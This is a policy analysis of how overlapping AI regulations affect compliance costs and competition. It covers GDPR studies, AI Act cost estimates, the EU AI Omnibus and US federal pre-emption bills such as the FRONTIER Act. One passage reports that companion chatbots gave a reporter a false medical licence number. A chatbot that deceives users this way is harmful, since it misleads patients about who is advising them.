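Much of the cost of complying with a set of rules does not depend on the number of users. A lawyer has to read the statute and an engineer has to build the notice whether a chatbot has 5,000 users or 500 million. A company also has to reconcile each new set of rules with all the earlier ones, so the number of pairs to reconcile grows faster than the number of sets.

Suppose a company pays €40,000 a year to comply with each regime and another €5,000 to reconcile each pair. Five regimes form ten pairs, and ten regimes form 45.

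| Regimes | Cost per year | Share of €1 million revenue | Share of €20 million revenue | Share of €2 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40,000 | 4% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 5 | €250,000 | 25% | 1.25% | 0.01% |
| 10 | €625,000 | 62.5% | 3.1% | 0.03% |

If companies keep 20% of their revenue as profit before these costs, one regime drives out those with less than €200,000 in revenue, and ten regimes drive out those with less than about €3.1 million.

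The example makes compliance look easier for large companies than it is. Some costs grow with the number of users, such as the salaries of the people at OpenAI who review conversations about self-harm. A large company also usually sells in more countries and so has to follow more sets of rules, while a start-up that serves only Denmark can ignore New York's. Regulators also tend to investigate well-known companies first.

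### Fragmented regulation in the United States

The best evidence on overlap itself comes from Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*. They used software to sort the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, and calculated each agency's share of the words on each topic. Their index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. A topic that one agency handles alone scores 0, while one split 75 to 25 between two agencies scores 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. They then scored each listed company based on how much of its annual report dealt with each topic.

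A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's score was associated with an increase in its overheads of about one cent per dollar of assets the following year. Its productivity and profitability fell slightly, and it had about six fewer competitors, compared with a median of 26. Fewer new publicly traded companies entered its industry, and more existing ones left. In the 2025 *Journal of Finance* version, Kalmenovitz and colleagues add that small firms in particular became more likely to leave.

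The researchers also asked whether companies suffer more from duplicate rules or from inconsistent ones. Agencies that write a document together are unlikely to contradict each other, so the researchers compared companies whose main topics were mostly covered by joint documents against all other companies. The effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller for companies with joint documents (0.43 against 0.55 on their scale). They conclude that inconsistency is the bigger burden. But on this measure, most of the effect remained even when agencies worked together, so coordination may not help as much as they imply in their summary.

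These results are correlations, although the researchers compared companies within the same industry and year and controlled for the amount of regulation. They cover only listed companies and federal agencies, so they leave out start-ups and state laws. They measure what overlap costs companies, not its benefits to the public.

Companies spent less on lobbying when more agencies regulated the same topics, probably because it was less clear whom to lobby. Fragmentation therefore seems to make it harder for companies to capture their regulators, according to a 2026 summary of the work by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. The summary also reports that officials were more likely to win promotion when their agency expanded beyond its core expertise, so some overlap may exist because it suits the regulators.

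### Websites after the GDPR

Johnson and colleagues studied the GDPR's effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising, video, visitor statistics and similar services. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 popular websites, using software that made each visit look like a French user's, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

One week after enforcement began on 25 May 2018, the sites used 15% fewer suppliers, and three quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, which mainly benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of the year, both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels. The change lasted only in advertising, which regulators had criticised most, with 6% fewer links to suppliers and concentration still 6.3% higher.

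The short-term figures are more reliable. The researchers had no comparable group of websites outside the law's reach, and the use of such suppliers had been growing for years, so they could not tell how much websites would have used them by the end of 2018 without the GDPR. They also point out that regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. The rebound could mean that small suppliers had learned to comply, or that websites had stopped worrying.

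The study also shows that a rule can help large firms even when small firms don't pay more for compliance. A website that is legally responsible for its suppliers has reason to choose those it trusts to follow the law, and it may trust Google more than a company it has never heard of. Sites with only a few European visitors cut more suppliers than sites with many. The researchers suspect this is because the GDPR's maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover.

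### Apps after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

The apps that left accounted on average for only about 3.3% of the market's usage, so their departure cannot have given much business to the large companies. The loss of new apps matters more. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, and the number that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the total, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*. Using a model of how people choose apps, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about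 a third in the long run.

It is hard to blame the GDPR for all of this because apps disappeared at similar rates outside the EU. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of the apps from EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the average figures ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The law may have affected developers everywhere, since it protects EU users wherever the developer is, or something else may have driven apps out. The researchers favour the GDPR because exits jumped in the quarter when it took effect. In the following quarter, apps that asked for sensitive permissions also left almost twice as often as others (29.7% against 15.6%). In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

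The gap between 29.7% and 15.6% is also relevant to safety. Apps that asked for the most private data were the most likely to leave, and the remaining apps became less intrusive, although that trend had begun earlier. A privacy regulator might consider some of these departures a success. The researchers' estimate of consumer losses does not include any value consumers place on privacy.

### How far the findings apply to AI

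The GDPR studies concern one law, so they can't show the effect of adding a fifth set of rules to four others. Kalmenovitz and colleagues measure regulatory overlap, but not in AI. Any inference about chatbots therefore has to combine both kinds of evidence.

The effects are likely to be small among the makers of the largest models, because training such a model costs so much that few start-ups could compete with OpenAI or Google even without any laws to obey. The companies that build on these models, with companion apps, health chatbots or hiring tools, are more like the developers in the Play Store. They can start cheaply, many fail, and nobody knows beforehand which will do well. Hiring a lawyer for every state could easily cost more than such a company earns.

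The preference for well-known suppliers under the GDPR probably carries over to rules on AI answers too. A hospital that buys a chatbot needs documentation from its maker and will have to defend its choice if something goes wrong, so it may choose the largest supplier even if a smaller one has the safer product. The fall in data sharing between companies is specific to the GDPR and has no equivalent under most rules on AI answers.

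Companies leaving the market could make answers safer. The five companion sites whose chatbots gave Spotlight PA's reporter a false medical licence number do not belong to any of the largest AI companies, and patients might be better off if such sites closed. But the worst operators don't always leave. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the day the EU banned them. An anonymous site abroad may ignore a law that a small, honest company in Dublin pays a lawyer to help it follow.

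### What the AI Act costs

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's costs dates from 2021, when the European Commission paid the think tank CEPS and two consultancies to study the draft law. They put the cost of meeting the requirements for a high-risk system at about €29,000 a year, or 17% of an assumed development cost of €170,000. A company without a quality management system would need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

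Fixed costs are lower per system for a company with more systems. After the initial expense, a company with one high-risk system would pay around €100,000 a year for it. A company with 50 would pay about €31,000 a year for each, if one quality management system could serve them all.

Also in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The CEPS researchers objected that the percentage was meant only for high-risk systems, a small part of the market, and only for companies not already doing any of the required work.

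When the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025, it estimated that extending reliefs to more small companies would save at least €225 million a year. It was promoting its own proposal, so it had a reason to prefer a high figure, as it had to prefer a low one in 2021. All three estimates cover only the AI Act. A company that makes a health chatbot would also have to count the costs of complying with device law, data protection and consumer law, and of coordinating compliance with all of them.

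### Reliefs and size thresholds

Legislators have tried to make compliance easier for smaller companies. According to White & Case, the AI Omnibus gives small and medium-sized companies, and now also "small mid-caps", simpler technical documentation, quality management requirements in proportion to their size, and lower penalties. The EU defines small mid-caps as companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets. These companies also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's supervision.

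The law firm warns that many of the substantive requirements stay the same. If the relief halved the cost of maintaining a quality management system, the company with one high-risk system would save about €36,000 of its €100,000 a year. It would still need the same outside assessment for a medical device, and its duties under the GDPR and consumer law would not change.

Other laws spare smaller companies some or all of their duties. The Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, applies only to developers of the most advanced models, as the privacy group EPIC points out. By contrast, SB 243 covers companion chatbot companies of any size, so an injured user can sue even a very small one.

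Exemptions can remove much of a rule's effect on new companies. The Cato Institute describes a study of 21,066 American firms with venture capital that might have gone public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had imposed expensive accounting controls on listed companies, but abolishing it would have raised the firms' average likelihood of listing only from 0.95% to 0.96%, because many were small enough to be exempt. A drawback of exemption thresholds is that some companies deliberately stay just below them.

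### Large companies that lobby against state laws

Many large companies object to overlapping rules, though they might be expected to welcome them if the rules protected them. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, complains in *Overlapping Agency Jurisdiction* of repeated inspections and requests for data. EPIC attributes to Big Tech the claim that state AI laws are too burdensome. It replies that more than 80% of the state AI bills introduced have failed and that most concern narrow uses of AI, so the stack of rules is smaller than the number of bills suggests. It also argues that clear duties can make development less risky for companies.

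In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light national rules over a patchwork of state laws. Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in start-ups, so its opposition to the patchwork also fits the claim that it hurts small companies.

But lobbying against a rule does not prove that the rule would hurt a large company's market position. In the example with ten regimes, a company with €2 billion in revenue pays €625,000 a year, and many competitors with €1 million in revenue disappear. The large company gains overall only if it earns more than that from their customers. It may not know whether it will, but it would certainly save the money if Congress blocked the state laws. A company can also oppose most state laws and still try to shape the ones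 that pass. McQue reported in 2026 that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. A company that helps write a rule can steer it towards safeguards that its own products already have and its smaller competitors would have to build.

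## Attempts to merge or rank the regimes

Legislators can deal with overlapping rules in three ways. They can exempt a sector from the general law, so that a medical chatbot, for example, is covered only by device law. They can keep every rule and give one regulator the lead. Or they can let a higher law override a lower one, as when federal law overrides state law. The EU relied mainly on the first two in the AI Omnibus, while Congress is still arguing about the third.

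| Tool | What a company gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Carving out a sector | One set of duties instead of two | A gap, if the sector's rules miss a risk that the general law covered |
| One lead regulator | One authority to deal with, though the duties stay the same | One slow authority delays every case |
| Higher law overrides lower | One rule instead of many | Protection stops at the level that the higher law sets |

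The GDPR already has lead regulators, and Holmen's long-pending complaint in Ireland shows the risk of delay.

### Floors and ceilings

A higher law can override a lower one in two ways. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed, such as the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Many states require more. A ceiling is a limit that states may not exceed, even to protect people better.

Suppose Congress required chatbots to remind teenagers every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and New York required a reminder every hour. If the federal rule were a floor, companies would have to remind New York's teenagers every hour. If it were a ceiling, New York's rule would be void and a reminder every three hours would be enough everywhere.

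Only a federal ceiling reduces the number of rules a company has to follow. A federal floor adds a rule to the state ones, and it doesn't help a company that already follows the strictest state rule everywhere. But a ceiling protects people only as well as the federal rule does, and if Congress blocks state laws without passing a rule of its own, people lose the protections in those laws.

The EU AI Act is mostly a ceiling on national rules, because its recitals bar member states from restricting AI systems further unless the Act allows it. For employees it is a floor, because Article 2(11), in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Germany could therefore give employees extra rights over a tool that ranks them for promotion, but it could not set its own conditions for selling the tool.

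The AI Act and the GDPR are harder to rank because both are EU regulations and neither outranks the other. The drafters therefore had to write into the AI Act that it leaves the GDPR largely intact.

### Hacker's list of clashes

Philipp Hacker, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on regulating ChatGPT, later examined how the AI Act fits with other EU laws in a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. According to heise online's *AI regulation*, he concluded that the Act complements those laws but is "insufficiently coordinated with them". He found problems in several fields:

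- A platform with a built-in chatbot may have to assess overlapping risks under both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act.
- Companies had no clear rules on when they may reuse personal data to train a model.
- Banks that use AI to assess risk have differing duties under data protection law and the AI Act.
- In healthcare, contradictory requirements could delay tools such as cancer detection, because approval bodies were already overstretched.

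Hacker also pointed to a case that the AI Act handled well. A bank that follows the existing EU rules on its internal organisation also meets the Act's requirement for a quality management system, according to reframe[Tech], the foundation's project on algorithms. Hacker wanted the European Commission and national regulators to create more such links in the short term, and legislators to remove the remaining contradictions later.

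### What the AI Omnibus merged

The Omnibus partly follows this advice. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission may limit some of the AI Act's high-risk duties for regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. It may do so only if the product's own law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the products and duties, which gives manufacturers a year to adjust before the duties apply.

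The Commission could plausibly relax the AI Act's rules on risk management and quality management for a certified tool that adjusts epilepsy medicines, because device law has its own. The human oversight rules would be harder to relax, because device law has no explicit equivalent. Lawyers may also disagree about what counts as equivalent. White & Case describes this power as covering sector laws with AI-specific requirements, but the article itself requires only an equivalent or higher level of protection.

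The power doesn't cover stand-alone high-risk systems, the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine, or the ban on nudification tools. It therefore doesn't help the firm in Hamburg that ranks job applicants.

The Omnibus gave machinery a fuller carve-out by moving it to a group of products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The EU must instead write those requirements into the sector's own law. If it is late, the AI in a factory robot could face lighter requirements after August 2028 than the AI in a medical device. The robot would still be regulated, since the existing machinery regulation covers some self-learning safety components. These changes do not affect a chatbot's answers.

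The Omnibus also lets a body that assesses products submit one application, and go through one procedure, to be designated under both the AI Act and a sector law. Some bodies that already assess products under sector law may also check high-risk AI for a transitional period while they wait for their designation. These changes should ease the shortage of assessors that worried Hacker, but the manufacturer still has to meet both laws.

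The last change concerns who enforces the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises certain AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. If another firm built a hospital chatbot on an OpenAI model, a national authority would normally supervise it. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large platforms or search engines.

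Grok inside X seems to qualify on both grounds. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against X, so one institution can now look at both the platform and the tool. However, the Commission's lead covers only the AI Act. The Irish data protection authority keeps its own inquiry into the Grok images, and a device regulator would still handle a medical chatbot. For most answers in the seven cases, the Omnibus changes which office enforces one of the laws but not how many laws apply.

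### What Europe has left open

Hans Graux and colleagues studied the same overlaps for the European Parliament in 2025. They thought most of the EU's digital laws made sense individually but were complicated in combination. For example, under the AI Act, a bank that uses AI to score borrowers must assess the effect on their fundamental rights, and the GDPR will usually require a data protection assessment of the same system. The bank may build one assessment on the other, but the two differ in scope. Graux and colleagues recommended joint guidance first, then modest amendments and, in the longer term, a more coherent set of digital laws.

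In a joint opinion on the Omnibus in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported simpler rules but warned against weaker protection. They wanted companies to use sensitive data in bias checks only where strictly necessary, and they opposed the Commission's plan to relieve companies of their duty to train staff in AI. Legislators adopted the strict necessity limit and compromised on training. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient.

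A larger dispute concerns proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill. The Commission wanted to clarify that information is not personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. In February, the two authorities urged legislators to reject this, arguing that it would narrow the GDPR considerably. The change would reduce overlap between the regimes by making the GDPR apply in fewer cases. For example, the operator of a stroke chatbot that holds no names or accounts might argue that "I had a stroke in March" is not personal data in its hands. If that argument succeeded, the GDPR's protection for health data would not apply.

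The Commission is also reviewing how its digital laws work together. It plans to finish this review, the Digital Fitness Check, in early 2027. That may be too late to influence the limits on the AI Act for regulated products, which are due that August.

### From the moratorium to the June draft

In the United States, proposed federal limits on state AI laws have gone from very broad to narrower. The moratorium that the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to use and laws that apply to everyone. Before the vote, negotiators had shortened the ban from ten years to five. A ban with that wording would have blocked California's crisis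 referral requirement for chatbots and Colorado's required notices to job applicants, with no federal equivalent to replace them.

The White House has kept asking for pre-emption. Besides issuing Executive Order 14365, it published recommendations in March 2026 that ask Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" while leaving states some authority. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes the recommendations. The "undue burdens" test could easily cover rules about AI outputs, because a company can call any required notice or referral a burden.

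In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety duties for the most advanced models with a limit on state laws, which would last three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). During that time, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Laws that apply to everyone and rules on what happens after a model's release would remain in force.

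Development is hard to separate from use. Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*, expected laws on chatbots and companion bots to survive. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, was less sure, because the draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and pre-release testing. He expected courts to look at what a law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law may do. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law might fall if companies could obey it only by retraining their models.

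Most of the rules for the distressed teenager would probably pass this test, because a company can add an AI notice, a time limit or a crisis number to the finished product without changing the model. A rule against encouraging emotional dependence is more likely to fail, since a company might have to change the model's manner through training. Bullock also thought that Colorado's SB 26-189 would almost certainly fail. That seems too strong for the part that gives rejected applicants an explanation, because the employer owes it after the tool is in use. The vendor's duty to describe its training data is more likely to fail.

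Critics also objected to the exchange itself. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock thought the federal safety duties were better than anything Congress had yet seen, but he judged the draft harmful overall because it would also stop states from passing stronger laws from 2027 through 2029. He would have accepted a narrower exchange in which federal rules on safety reports, audits and incidents replaced only the state rules on those subjects.

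### The FRONTIER Act

The next version came close to that. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments and narrowed the pre-emption, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. In it, Bullock called the result "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though still flawed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, having that work audited by outsiders, and reporting incidents. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

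States could still pass laws that apply to everyone, regulate how companies and people use AI, and protect minors from harm, including through age checks and parental controls. The Act would therefore leave in place nearly all the state rules in the seven cases, including New York's rules for minors and Colorado's hiring law. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsors' summary lists three laws the Act would displace, all concerning developers of the most advanced models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

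The clause on incident reports may go further than the sponsors intended. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and its examples include serious failures of a safeguard as well as catastrophic harm. It might therefore pre-empt a state law requiring OpenAI to report the deaths of adult users such as Bowen Wan.

The ceiling also covers some developers that the federal duties do not. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would have to publish a safety framework. A company that trained a very large model on a smaller budget would have no such federal duty, and the pre-emption would stop states from imposing one.

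The bill also drops the June draft's time limit, so its ban on state laws would be permanent. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that nothing ties the ban to the federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, for example as compelled speech, the ban would remain with nothing to replace the state laws, though one more sentence in the bill could prevent this.

The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department the lead among federal agencies. In June 2026 the government used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to a model, which in practice meant withdrawing it. Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would do this through emergency orders, which a court could review once they were final. The FTC would still deal with ordinary deception.

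### The autumn proposals

In September three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), but the negotiators had published no text. Its federal duties concern the most advanced models, but it is unclear how many state laws it would displace, because a bill that regulates a few companies can still block state rules for many others.

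In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It too would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. House plans in November would instead keep stronger state laws in force, making the federal rules a minimum.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Duration | Effect on rules about outputs |
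|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, rejected July 2025 | Most laws aimed at AI | Ten years, later five | Would have blocked most of them |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development | Three years | Spares most, but doubtful where only retraining would do |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' safety disclosures, audits and incident reports | Permanent | Very little, except perhaps incident reports |
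| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, extent unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Some, wording under revision | Unknown | Unclear |
| House plans, November 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | – | Leaves the stronger ones in force |

The FRONTIER Act would do little for companies that want a single national rule for chatbot answers. It was the only one of the 2026 texts formally introduced by September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and showed the bill in committee that month. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses. New York's new rules for minors and Colorado's hiring law take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.
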